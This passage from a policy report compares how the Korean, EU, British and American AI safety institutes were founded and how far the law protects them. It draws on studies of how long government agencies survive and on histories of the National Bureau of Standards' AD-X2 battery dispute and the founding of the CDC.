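| | Korean institute | European AI Office | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded by | Science ministry, 2024 | European Commission, 2024 | Prime minister and technology secretary, 2023 |
| Legal basis in an act | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | AI Act, in force August 2024 | None |
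| Where it sits | State laboratory | DG CONNECT | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026; Cabinet Office since then |
| Who can compel developers | Science ministry | Commission, through the Office | Nobody |
| Largest fine | ₩30 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (general-purpose models) | None |

The EU's AI Act protects the supervision of general-purpose models more than it protects the AI Office, which does the supervising. Peter Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit in a speech, but the Commission could drop this supervision only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments changed the act. The act does leave the Commission free to organize its own departments, and the 2024 decision allows for later revision by the Commission. The Commission could divide the Office, move it or replace its managers, as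 long as the supervision continued.

Korea's law protects the institute less. If Article 12 only permits the minister to operate an institute, the act makes closing it politically awkward but not illegal. The main practical gain is that a minister who wants to keep the institute no longer has to rely on general powers to justify it.

Neither law gives the evaluator much independence. The AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce other parts of it to act independently and impartially, but it does not require this of the AI Office, which prepares decisions for the commissioners to adopt. The Act could hardly give the Office a right to publish a finding against the Commission's wishes, because the two are legally the same body.

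This could matter when a case involves an American company, since the commissioners are also responsible for trade with the United States. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the trade commissioner's objections had delayed a competition fine on Google during a tariff dispute. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, but the commissioners might find it harder to ignore trade when restricting an American AI model.

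There is a reasonable case for leaving such decisions to politicians. Withdrawing a popular model could disrupt thousands of businesses, and the European Parliament can question commissioners and, in an extreme case, force all of them to resign. The case for giving politicians control over the evidence behind those decisions is weaker. Commissioners could keep the final say over a fine or a recall while the Office published its technical findings on its own authority, but the act doesn't separate these powers.

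### Cooperation with an evaluator that can fine

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers some evidence that developers will still share information with a body that has statutory powers. Opponents of giving the British institute such powers fear that developers would share less with it. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories of that chapter promise to send the Office their safety plans and a report on the risks of each of their most capable models.

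Signing the code was voluntary, but it gave companies a simpler way to show that they were complying with mandatory duties. The prospect of enforcement therefore seems to have produced more disclosure, at least on paper, though Meta refused to sign.

One case suggests that a legal mandate alone does not make developers share their models early. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos to the British institute but not to the AI Office. The act had been in force for 20 months, and the Commission would gain the power to fine in less than four months. Anthropic may have chosen the British institute because its testers had more experience with frontier models and Britain has closer intelligence ties with the United States, so the case does not show that the coming fines put Anthropic off.

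Since August, companies have had a clearer reason to be careful, because an engineer who helps the Office test a model informally may reveal a violation that the Commission can punish. The Commission could promise not to use such information in ordinary cases, but it would then be ignoring violations it knew about. But a company that refuses to talk informally may receive a formal request with a deadline, and most would probably prefer to talk.

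Araujo and colleagues thought companies kept cooperating because they feared a stricter law. That motive is weaker in Europe, where such a law already exists. Companies there have good reason to send the required documents and answer questions, but less reason to offer a model for testing months before release. If they give early access only to testers who cannot fine them, the AI Office could end up knowing less than any other institute about upcoming models, while having the most power over those already on sale.

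Korea has largely avoided this problem by keeping the fines small and giving the ministry the power to impose them. A developer risks little whether or not it works with the Korean institute. The institute will therefore have to attract developers mainly through the quality of its testing, which will be difficult if it stays near its planned size of 30 people.

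## How long agencies founded by executive action last

The AI safety institutes are at most three years old, too young to show how long such bodies last. Studies of older agencies, most of them American, offer some evidence that a founding statute helps an agency last longer, but the effect is smaller and less certain than a simple comparison of lifespans suggests.

### Agencies that presidents create alone

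*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) counts 425 American agencies that began between 1946 and 1995 and were important enough to appear in the federal government's official manual. Congress created 180 by statute. The other 245, or 58%, came from executive action, which included executive orders by presidents and orders by department heads. Until the 1980s, presidents could also create agencies by sending Congress reorganization plans, which took effect unless Congress objected in time.

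| Founded by | Agencies | Mean years lasted | Share with their own line in the federal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 | 71% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 42% |
| Department order | 172 | 12.1 | 49% |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 18.6 | 87% |

The department order is closest to how Gina Raimondo founded the American institute. The mean lifespans are too low for every group because an agency that still existed when the data ended in 1997 counts only up to that date, a problem statisticians call censoring.

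Agencies founded by reorganization plan lasted slightly longer than those founded by statute. This is partly because presidents stopped using such plans in the 1980s, so every agency in the group had time to last more than a decade. The group also includes prominent bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and Congress had a chance to block each of them. So an agency's importance and its support in Congress may matter as much as the kind of document that created it.

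Howell and Lewis also modelled when presidents create agencies by executive action. They measured how divided Congress was by comparing members' voting records within and between the two chambers. The probability that a new agency came from executive action was 10% higher under a fairly divided Congress than under a fairly united one on one measure, and 18% higher on another. War also raised the probability. Presidents were less likely to act alone when the other party controlled Congress, perhaps because opponents could refuse to fund the new agency.

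Presidents also kept more control over the agencies they founded. No agency created by executive or department order had a head with a fixed term, compared with 31% of those created by statute. The American center's directors have no protection from dismissal, which is usual for an agency of this type.

### Hazard rates, with an example

A hazard rate is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, estimated these rates for almost the same set of agencies. By the end of 1997, the government had ended 251 of the 426 agencies (59%, although the article gives 62%). The agencies in his model existed for a combined 6,477 years, so the average hazard was about 3.9% a year.

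This was much higher than earlier work had suggested. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman looked at 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had disappeared. His method missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, which biased his sample towards long-lived agencies. He also found no difference between agencies with and without a statute, whereas Lewis found a large one.

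Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic of an agency multiplies its hazard, or its risk of ending at a given time. The coefficient for a founding statute was −0.73, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.48 (*e*^−0.73). Agencies founded by statute therefore had about half the hazard of those founded without one.

Suppose an agency founded by executive action has a 5% chance of ending each year. A similar agency with a statute would have a 2.4% chance (5% × 0.48). After ten years, about 60 of 100 agencies without a statute would still exist, compared with about 78 of 100 with one. The 5% figure is illustrative, and the real risk changes as agencies age.

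The hazard also rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was founded, which would raise the 5% in the example to more than 8%. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. The hazard was highest when the party that had not created the agency controlled both, as happened to the American institute in January 2025.

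### What a statute adds

Agencies with a statute often have other protections, and the 2002 estimate may partly reflect their effects. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) therefore examined five features separately: a founding statute, exemption from the president's reorganization plans, freedom from normal review by the White House budget office, fixed terms for an agency's leaders, and a requirement that those leaders come from more than one party. Each feature was associated with longer agency survival, though the evidence on fixed terms was weak.

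A statute alone lengthened an agency's expected life by about 63%. For agencies with none of the model's other features (a regulatory function, a governing board or their own budget line), the coefficients imply that half would last more than 9.6 years without a statute and more than 15.6 years with one. The American center nearly fits that description.

Lewis put the difference in the chance of survival at 10 to 15 percentage points after fifteen years and 20 to 30 points after fifty. The fifty-year figure is doubtful because only agencies created in the late 1940s could have reached that age by 1997, and because the coefficients in his main model imply a gap of at most about 14 points at any age, with everything else equal.

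A statute might protect an agency partly because closing the agency usually takes another statute. Lewis proposed a second reason, which is that an agency shielded from the president tends to stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end it. He pointed out that agencies with fixed terms or party-balance rules tended to last longer, although neither feature makes an agency legally harder to close. But he had no direct measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume that the shielded agencies were closer to what Congress wanted.

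If he was right, the bills on the American center would give it only part of the protection Congress can provide. They would make the center harder to close, but none limits the dismissal of its director.

### Weak from the start?

Some agencies founded by executive action may also have struggled however they were founded. Howell and Lewis argue that presidents prefer a statute, because it lasts, and act alone when Congress is too divided to pass one. If so, some of these agencies have short lives because they never had enough support, which is also why they lacked a statute.

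President Franklin Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order to fight racial discrimination in the defence industries. Congress would not pass any civil-rights measure at the time, so he paid for the commission out of discretionary funds. A statute might have protected the commission, but a bill to establish it in law and let it issue binding orders died in committee. Later presidents replaced it with a series of new bodies.

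The Peace Corps, by contrast, shows that an agency can build support quickly once it exists. President Kennedy created it by executive order after Republicans had dismissed the idea of sending volunteers abroad as a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress took up a statute, the Corps had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and it would have been difficult to refuse it funding. Lewis's models classify agencies by how they began, so some of those counted as executive creations may have survived because Congress later passed a statute establishing them.

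Lewis tried to allow for selection by adjusting for an agency's function and size, whether its founders meant it to be temporary, and the political conditions at its founding. The effect of a statute remained in each version of the analysis. But he acknowledged that he lacked the ideal measure, which was an agency's support among the people it served.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) compares agencies with similar origins. Its 63 organizations were all founded in Roosevelt's first term, during the Depression and under a Democratic president and Congress. Sixteen still existed in 2007. By then, the 25 created by law had lasted an average of 36.9 years, and the eight created by executive or department order had lasted an average of 8.5 years.

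Once the model controlled for other differences, such as whether an organization provided emergency relief, neither founding route had a statistically significant effect. This weakens the case that the statute itself made the difference, but eight organizations are too few to settle the question. The estimated hazard was still 60% to 100% higher for organizations founded by executive or department order than for the comparison group, though the margin of error included no difference.

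Some effects reversed as organizations aged. Those outside any existing agency were at greater risk for about their first five and a half years and at lower risk later, so a young institute may benefit from being inside an existing agency. In one model, closeness to the president helped for about four years and then became a disadvantage, but the pattern changed when Boin and colleagues measured closeness differently. This finding is therefore too unreliable to predict how moving towards the White House will affect the American center.

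### The British evidence

A British government with a majority can usually pass an act, so a statute should protect an agency less in Britain than in the United States. Dommett and Skelcher (2014) point out in *Opening the Black Box of Administrative Reform* that the theory that design protects agencies comes from American federal politics, and that agencies are easier to reform in parliamentary systems.

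*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) covers British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These are units inside departments with their own chief executives and performance targets, and ministers usually create them without an act of Parliament. The study therefore cannot compare agencies founded by act with those founded by executive action, but the agencies it covers are more like the AI Security Institute than most American agencies are.

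Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, particularly those that received a lot of media attention. An agency's performance against its targets made no measurable difference to its risk of closure, and the agencies that replaced closed ones did no better. Agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to be closed.

These results cast doubt on the claim that reputation protects an institute, since a minister who wants to make a mark can close a body that does its job well. But a body can meet official targets without having much of a reputation. Few developers or foreign governments would protest if a minister closed a competent office that processes forms, while they might protest the closure of the AI Security Institute. The finding on money suggests that compulsory fees, which one American draft proposed, would give an institute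 some protection.

O'Leary (2015) examined the British coalition government's October 2010 list of public bodies to abolish or merge and found no significant effect of political turnover. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as others to be on the list. He studied one government's decisions at one moment, whereas James and colleagues followed changes of minister over two decades, so both results could be right. In *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* (2014), Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British bodies at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Bodies meant to make regulatory promises believable, for instance by assuring investors that rules would not change with each election, were less likely to end. The AI Security Institute makes no rules, so it does not have this role.

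### When a renamed agency counts as dead

All these figures depend on what a researcher counts as the end of an agency. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He did not count a change of name alone or the transfer of a whole agency to another department. Boin and colleagues also treated an organization as surviving if only its name and some functions had changed, but they counted every merger or split as an end.

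Applied to recent events, the two rules mostly agree, but not on the founding of the British institute.

| Event | Lewis | Boin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce becomes an institute; some of its work stays with the department (2023) | Probably alive, since it stayed in the same department | Probably dead, since its work was split |
| American institute gets a new name and revised tasks (2025) | Alive | Alive |
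| British institute moves whole to the Cabinet Office (2026) | Alive | Alive |
| British host department is broken up (2026) | Dead | Dead |

The rule for counting new agencies creates a further difficulty. Howell and Lewis counted an agency as new if its name and functions differed from those of any existing agency. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute and added the evaluation of foreign models to its work, so a researcher could record a new agency without recording the end of the old one. That choice would also affect estimates of political turnover, because the center would be counted as starting under President Trump rather than President Biden.

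A change of name can also help an agency survive. Boin and colleagues suspect that the ability to adapt matters as much as clever design, though they did not measure it. Dropping the word "safety" made the American institute easier for a new administration to keep. But a dataset that counts renaming as survival cannot show whether the agency lost tasks or standing, which requires comparing its work before and after. In both Britain and the United States, most of the testing continued after the renaming.

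Terminations in the data can also be misleading, because an agency's work may continue elsewhere. In 1995 Congress closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of the staff and functions went to the US Geological Survey. Each counts as one termination, which Lewis accepted because he was measuring how long organizational structures last. He noted that the government rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on.

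### What the base rates imply for the institutes

Based on Lewis's 2004 coefficients, about 80% of agencies like the American center, with no statute and no other protection, would survive their first three years, so the center's survival so far is unremarkable. Its survival under a president of the opposing party is slightly better evidence that it will last, because a change to such a president raises the risk of termination by about two-thirds. Even so, most agencies survived any given year under an unfriendly president.

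The odds of surviving ten years are closer to even. A statute would probably improve them, but the evidence does not support a specific estimate of how many years it would add, especially outside the United States.

The comparison is loose because the American studies left out research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government's manual. A $10 million unit inside NIST might well have been excluded. The published rates could understate the risk to such a unit, because its host can easily absorb it, or overstate the risk, because it costs little to keep and may attract little attention. Lewis found no clear effect of having a separate budget line, his main measure of size, but all the agencies he studied were large enough to be listed.

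NIST's statute does not make the center a statutory agency for this purpose. If the commerce secretary closed the center and moved its tests to the National Security Agency, NIST and the testing would continue, but the center would count as terminated. The statistics also leave out most of what has happened to the center since 2025. These datasets would have counted it as surviving throughout, even though it lost its first director, dropped a second after four days, and reportedly had to stop publishing.

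## The National Bureau of Standards and the battery additive dispute

In 1953 a commerce secretary forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, after the bureau found that a car-battery additive did not work. For the American center, which NIST hosts, this is the closest precedent for a government tester reaching a finding that its own department dislikes.

### A founding act about measurement

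Congress created the bureau in 1901, a year after the Treasury secretary proposed a national standards laboratory. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* reproduces the paragraph of the act that set out the bureau's functions. The bureau was to keep the national standards of measurement, compare other standards with them, test measuring instruments, and determine physical constants and the properties of materials. It could also work on "the solution of problems which arise in connection with standards", a phrase one staff member likened to a "license to steal".

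A new act in 1950 listed the bureau's functions in more detail and added the testing of materials, supplies and equipment. It also transferred authority for these functions from the bureau, which had held it under the 1901 act, to the commerce secretary, in line with a reorganization of the whole department. The president appointed the director and could dismiss him at any time.

Testing commercial products was a tiny part of the bureau's work. In 1952 it spent about $25,000, or 0.05% of its budget, on tests for regulators. The staff knew that publishing a result with the product's name could make or ruin a company. The bureau normally tested a product only when another agency asked, reported only to that agency, and kept brand names out of its own publications.

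### Testing AD-X2

Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer from Oakland, California, began selling the battery additive AD-X2 in the late 1940s. His company claimed that the additive could restore about 70% of batteries discarded because of "sulfation". When a lead-acid battery discharges, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging converts them back. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the crystals grow and harden, and the battery becomes difficult to charge.

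According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, NIST's official history of the dispute, the bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was essentially a mixture of sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt) and magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt). The bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped.

Ritchie nevertheless had many satisfied customers. He instructed them to charge the battery slowly, in repeated cycles of charge and discharge, which can revive a sulfated battery without any additive. A fair test therefore had to compare treated batteries with untreated ones that received the same care. The bureau often did this within a single battery, adding AD-X2 to some cells and leaving at least one alone. The staff mainly measured capacity (how much charge a battery delivers) and charging efficiency, but also looked at temperature, water loss and sediment. Old batteries differ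 a good deal, so the bureau needed many. Between March 1952 and May 1953 it tested AD-X2 on 102 old batteries and 24 new ones.

The most careful test, in June 1952, followed a procedure that Ritchie had supplied, with some changes. Staff treated a randomly chosen half of the batteries. Only the bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, had the list of treated batteries, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favour either group, even unconsciously. A panel that included Ritchie's representatives later examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart.

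Someone guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting ten batteries correctly into two groups of five, so success would have been strong evidence for the additive. The panel's failure was weaker evidence against it, because an inspection of ten batteries can easily miss a small benefit. But the electrical measurements showed no benefit either.

Astin had told Ritchie in advance that he expected him to accept the result. Ritchie refused, mainly because the bureau had changed the rule on diluting the acid. His procedure required testers to replace some acid with water whenever its density rose above a set limit. AD-X2 itself makes the acid slightly denser, so testers might have diluted only the treated batteries, which would have spoiled the comparison. The bureau raised the limit and planned to dilute all the batteries on a charging line together if enough exceeded it. Astin thought Ritchie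 had agreed to this but had nothing in writing. Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation". He and his supporters also argued that only tests on batteries in everyday use could settle the matter.

In December 1952 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that AD-X2 did affect batteries. The Senate Small Business Committee, whose staff had asked for the tests, issued a press release in which its consultant presented the results as complete support for Ritchie's claims. But MIT had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value, and its team had used very dilute acid, found only in nearly flat batteries. The bureau could reproduce only one of MIT's eight findings, that treated cells produced smaller bubbles while charging, and ordinary salts had the same effect.

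### How Weeks removed Astin and took him back

On 24 February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". President Eisenhower had taken office a month earlier, and his commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had sat on the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. At Weeks's request the postmaster general suspended the order after three days.

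On 4 March Craig Sheaffer, an assistant secretary under Weeks, ordered the bureau to stop giving out information on battery additives. On 24 March he told Astin that the secretary wanted his resignation. Astin, who had tried and failed to meet Weeks, submitted it. The news broke on 31 March. That afternoon Weeks told the Senate committee that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". He also promised to withdraw the bureau's publications on additives until someone had tested AD-X2 again. In mid-April the bureau completed a long account of its evidence, *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), but a notice on the cover said that only the Commerce Department could release it.

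Scientists reacted within days. History Today's *AD-X2* reports that on 3 April employees found two dozen carnations at the bureau's gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions. The Federation of American Scientists protested on 4 April and the American Physical Society on 8 April. As many as 400 employees threatened to resign. The bureau also developed weapons, and with the country still at war in Korea, its head of ordnance warned that the dismissal had put the entire weapons programme in "extreme jeopardy".

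On 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the bureau and its battery tests. Astin had suggested such a review before his dismissal and received no answer. Two weeks after the announcement, he defended the bureau's values to about 500 physicists, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

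Astin's audience at the Senate hearings in June was harder to convince. According to the historian Martin (2025), he tried to explain that a laboratory test is more informative than a field test because testers can control the conditions and measure more accurately. The committee's Republican chairman, Edward Thye, kept returning to the customers who bought AD-X2 again and "can't be all fools". The committee concluded that the additive's value was still an open question.

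Weeks then gave way completely. TIME quoted him as saying that Astin would stay as "a member of my team". Martin links this decision to the Academy's reports, which came out in October and supported both the tests and the bureau's conduct. But he also cites a Federation of American Scientists bulletin of 23 August with the headline "Astin affair resolved", so Weeks apparently decided before the reports came out. The Post Office also dropped its case in August, because it could not prove that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone. Astin remained director until 1969, and Ritchie was free to keep selling AD-X2.

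### The secretary's case

Weeks's best argument was that the bureau had power over companies even though it could not ban their products. Its findings could lead one agency to act against a company's advertising and another to block its mail, and a small company might not be able to afford the experts it needed to fight back. AD-X2 did no serious harm, and customers who thought it useless could stop buying it. Weeks also considered the bureau his responsibility, and the 1950 act supported this view.

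The bureau had given Ritchie some reason to doubt its fairness. Its battery chief tested AD-X2 on his own initiative in January 1949, but five months later he still wrote as if he had not. In 1950 the bureau broke its own rule on brand names by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a private group supported by businesses, publish its finding on AD-X2. The group distributed 50,000 copies.

The market was a poor test of AD-X2 because customers could not see how their batteries would have performed without it. Repeat purchases showed that they were satisfied but not that the additive had helped. Weeks also went further than his argument required. He could have had the postal ban lifted and let the bureau keep publishing, so that customers could weigh its tests against Ritchie's testimonials, but his department withheld information that buyers needed. His argument is also weaker for products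 that can injure people who never bought them than for a mostly harmless additive, and AI safety institutes mainly test for dangers to such people.

### What the bureau lost

A committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the bureau's wider work and reported on 15 October 1953 that the bureau was sound but lacked money for its own programmes. In the 1953 financial year Congress appropriated $7.4 million for the bureau, while other agencies, mainly the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, paid it about $40 million. Proximity fuzes and guided missiles accounted for $20 million of the work.

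The committee made ten recommendations, including that the bureau do more basic measurement work and less repetitive testing, take advice from scientific societies, and transfer its weapons projects to the Defense Department. It also proposed that the secretary take charge of policy on testing commercial products and that the director handle only the technical side. This recommendation favoured Weeks on the question behind the dispute, although he had failed to remove Astin.

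The bureau transferred about 2,000 people to military laboratories in September, before the date on Kelly's report. This was about two-fifths of its authorized staff of 4,781. NIST attributes the transfer only partly to the AD-X2 affair. The committee had good reasons of its own for recommending it, because weapons work took up space, brought secrecy and drew staff away from measurement. The bureau's appropriation fell from $8.7 million in 1950 to $5.7 million in the 1954 financial year, though the decline had begun before Weeks took office. He later supported larger budgets, and the appropriation was $8.4 million by 1957.

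### Statute, reputation or allies

The founding statute did little to protect Astin. It did not stop Weeks from demanding his resignation or Sheaffer from halting publication. It would have made the bureau hard to close, but Weeks was not trying to close it. The statute helped Astin mainly by creating a visiting committee of outside experts who reported to the secretary. Members of that committee privately urged Weeks to change his mind.

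The bureau's scientific reputation mattered more, but mostly among scientists. Thye's committee did not accept the statistical reasoning that had convinced the scientists. Martin therefore calls the outcome a political and institutional victory rather than a factual one. The visiting committee's behaviour supports his view. Its members had doubts about Astin and at first considered using the crisis to replace him with a director they preferred, but defended him when they saw how much was at stake for government science. In May one of them wrote that Astin was "now a symbol rather than anything else".

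Allies outside government and employees who could easily find work elsewhere probably saved Astin's job. They acted because they valued what the bureau had built up over 50 years, which fits Carpenter's account of how a reputation protects an agency. Collin Burns had too little time to become a symbol at the American center, because the administration dropped him after four days in 2026.

The case of Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, is a reason not to rely too much on this kind of protection. Condon was a more famous physicist than Astin and had the support of his staff, but he resigned in 1951 after years of accusations from the House Un-American Activities Committee. He said he was leaving for financial reasons, though NIST concludes that the accusations were a major factor. The bureau had the same statute and much the same reputation under both directors. Martin suggests that Astin's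 calm manner and quiet politics made him less threatening to legislators than the outspoken Condon.

The win was also incomplete because, as far as NIST can determine, the department never lifted its ban on distributing the old publications about battery additives. Scientists had rallied to defend the director's job, which was a clearer cause than a technical circular. A government that wants to control a testing agency may therefore meet less resistance if it keeps the director and restricts what the agency publishes.

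### A change of name by act of Congress

The bureau dropped "National" from its name in 1903 and restored it in 1934, according to NIST. In 1988, Congress renamed it the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act and broadened its mandate. American manufacturers were losing ground to Japanese rivals, and the act's supporters wanted the bureau to help. It kept its measurement work but was also asked to make American industry more competitive by helping companies develop technology, modernize their factories and bring products to market sooner. The act also set up a grant program for risky industrial research and a network of centers to advise manufacturers.

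The 1988 renaming took much longer than Howard Lutnick's press statement of 2025. The new name was part of a large trade bill, and President Reagan vetoed an earlier version in May because of an unrelated rule on factory closures. He signed the final version in August. But Congress, unlike Lutnick, could add to the agency's legal functions and authorize money for them. The competitiveness mission also gives later commerce secretaries a statutory reason to ask any unit inside NIST, including the AI center, to help American companies.

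The functions set out in the 1988 act have been harder to remove than a task assigned in a press statement. During his first term, President Trump repeatedly proposed ending federal support for the manufacturing centers, but Congress continued to fund them. The grant programme ended only after Congress passed another act in 2007 to abolish it.

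## The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: founded by administrative order

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency of the United States, never had a founding act like the one Congress passed for the National Bureau of Standards. The US Public Health Service opened it by administrative order in July 1946, as a small office that mostly fought malaria. In the 2025 financial year, its core programmes had more than $9 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the CDC Do?*. The CDC's reputation came from decades of work rather than a statute, so its recent history is a good test of how much such a reputation can protect an agency.

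### A wartime programme and its borrowed powers

During the Second World War, the Public Health Service ran Malaria Control in War Areas, a programme that killed mosquitoes around military training camps in the South. Most of the camps had closed by 1946, but officials wanted to keep the programme's expertise. Joseph Mountin, a senior official in the service, turned it into the Communicable Disease Center, based in Atlanta. It began with fewer than 400 employees, mostly engineers and entomologists. According to CDC's *Our History*, only seven were medical officers, and more than half the staff worked on malaria.

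Mountin did not need a new law because the Public Health Service Act of 1944 already let the service study diseases, publish health information and help states control outbreaks. In the Congressional Research Service report *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, Sekar (2024) cites a historian's judgement that the service had all the authority it needed and lacked only money. Congress supplied the money through the annual budget. The American AI center began in much the same way, relying on powers in NIST's statutes.

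Two reorganization plans later gave the executive more control over the center. A 1953 plan moved the Public Health Service into a new department, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A 1966 plan transferred the service's functions to the secretary, who could reassign them to any officer or agency in the department. Congress confirmed both plans by statute in the 1980s.

CDC still has no single act that defines its mission and structure, but many laws now refer to it. When Congress changed its name in 1992, it had to amend 34 sections of the Public Health Service Act and seven other acts. Congress has also written some of CDC's centers into law, including one for birth defects. It directs much of the agency's other work through the budget, which specified amounts for 18 programmes in 1990 and more than 140 in 2023. Although none of these laws created CDC, an administration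 that wanted to abolish it would have to deal with dozens of them that give it work or money.

Criticism of CDC during the COVID-19 pandemic revived calls for a founding statute. The agency's first test for the virus was faulty, and many people found its advice confusing. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House health subcommittee, complained that Congress had never spoken "in a single voice" about CDC's mission. Supporters of a statute argued that the agency had taken on too many subjects and neglected infectious disease. The association of state health officials replied that the mission was already clear. Sekar points out that general powers had let CDC respond to new problems such as lung injuries from vaping.

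CDC's own review only partly supports the critics. It found that staff were too divided by health topic, but also that the agency rewarded scientists more for publishing papers than for acting quickly. A statute listing fewer diseases would not change those incentives.

### Mountin's remit and Langmuir's investigators

Mountin wanted the center to deal with every communicable disease except tuberculosis and venereal disease, which had their own units in Washington, and to help states when they asked. He told his staff that, to survive, it had to become a center for epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations. The historian Elizabeth Etheridge gives this account in an anniversary article published by CDC (1996).

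In 1949 Alexander Langmuir arrived to run the epidemiology branch. He set up the center's first disease surveillance programme, in which staff collected reports of cases, analysed them and sent the results to people who could act on them. The programme soon confirmed that malaria, the center's original target and the largest item in its budget, had long since disappeared from the country.

The center kept its way of working, however. In *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980), Langmuir called the service "a natural outgrowth" of the philosophy behind the wartime malaria work. As its founder, he had some reason to exaggerate continuity, but the evidence supports him. Helping state health departments was the center's main job in the 1940s and was still one of CDC's three main activities in 2024. This fits the narrower version of the imprinting claim, that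 an agency's functions persist while the subjects it works on change.

The center's survival was still uncertain in the early 1950s. The Public Health Service cared more about the fast-growing National Institutes of Health, and construction of a proper headquarters began only more than a decade after Emory University gave the land. Congress was more sympathetic to the center than the service or the White House budget office was.

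In 1955, some children who had received the new Salk polio vaccine developed polio. The surgeon general asked Langmuir to find out how far the problem extended, and within days his staff traced it to one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories (Schultz and Schaffner, *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*, 2015). Sekar reports that 80% of the cases involved a product that made up 10% of the vaccine supply. If children received each product in proportion to its supply, those who got this one were about 36 times as likely as other vaccinated children to be reported as cases. The government withdrew the product and resumed vaccination. Etheridge credits this investigation and the center's tracking of the 1957 influenza epidemic with establishing its credibility and ensuring its survival.

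As its reputation grew, the center took over other programmes, including those for venereal disease in 1957, tuberculosis in 1960 and quarantine in 1967. The venereal disease programme included the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had been observing Black men with untreated syphilis since 1932. CDC continued the study until the press exposed it in 1972, long after penicillin had become an effective treatment.

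### Whether the fear of biological warfare narrowed the remit

Langmuir founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951, during the Korean War, when American officials feared an attack with biological weapons. The service trained young doctors in epidemiology and sent them to investigate outbreaks during two-year appointments. Langmuir promoted it as a defence programme. When he and a colleague presented it to the American Public Health Association that October, they used the title *Biological Warfare Defense*.

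In practice, the officers mostly investigated ordinary outbreaks. A germ attack would at first look much like a natural epidemic, so the government needed people who could investigate both, and they could work on natural epidemics in the meantime. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, finds that concern about biological warfare and the growing number of vaccines helped the young agency win funding and a wider role. Langmuir's staff later extended surveillance to chronic disease and injuries.

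In 1999, CDC set up a national stockpile of emergency drugs and a network of laboratories to detect biological and chemical threats. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress expanded CDC's emergency programmes. CDC originally developed one of its surveillance systems to detect bioterrorism, and now also uses it to track drug overdoses, suicides and food poisoning.

In both periods, funding justified on security grounds also supported a wider remit. It is less clear whether the agency needed that justification, since Congress might have funded epidemiologists to deal with polio and influenza anyway. Security work can also be moved out of the agency, as when another part of HHS took over the drug stockpile.

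An emphasis on security widened CDC's remit, but it doesn't always have that effect. CDC didn't have to give up its work on ordinary diseases to get defence money, whereas the British AI institute lost bias as a subject when it turned to security. CDC could also publish most of what it learned about natural outbreaks, while research on how to attack a computer network is much harder to share.

### Five names and one set of initials

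| Year | Name | Reason for the change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Communicable Disease Center | Work beyond malaria | Public Health Service |
| 1967 | National Communicable Disease Center | No reason recorded in CDC's notice of 1992 | Executive |
| 1970 | Center for Disease Control | Work on non-communicable conditions | Executive |
| 1980 | Centers for Disease Control | Reorganization, with more emphasis on health promotion | Executive |
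| 1992 | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Recognition of its role in prevention | Congress |

Every name except the short-lived one of 1967 fitted the initials CDC, though the 1992 name would normally have been shortened to "CDCP". In a notice that year, CDC wrote that Congress had "specified" that it should keep the old initials because the public and health professionals recognized them. But U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-531* (1992) provides only that the change of name does not prohibit the director from using "CDC", which left the choice to the agency.

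The CDC's name mostly changed after its work did. Its staff were studying cancer and malnutrition in the 1950s, well before it took a name in 1970 that covered those subjects. In 2025, by contrast, Howard Lutnick announced the American AI center's new name and new tasks together.

### The rider on gun research

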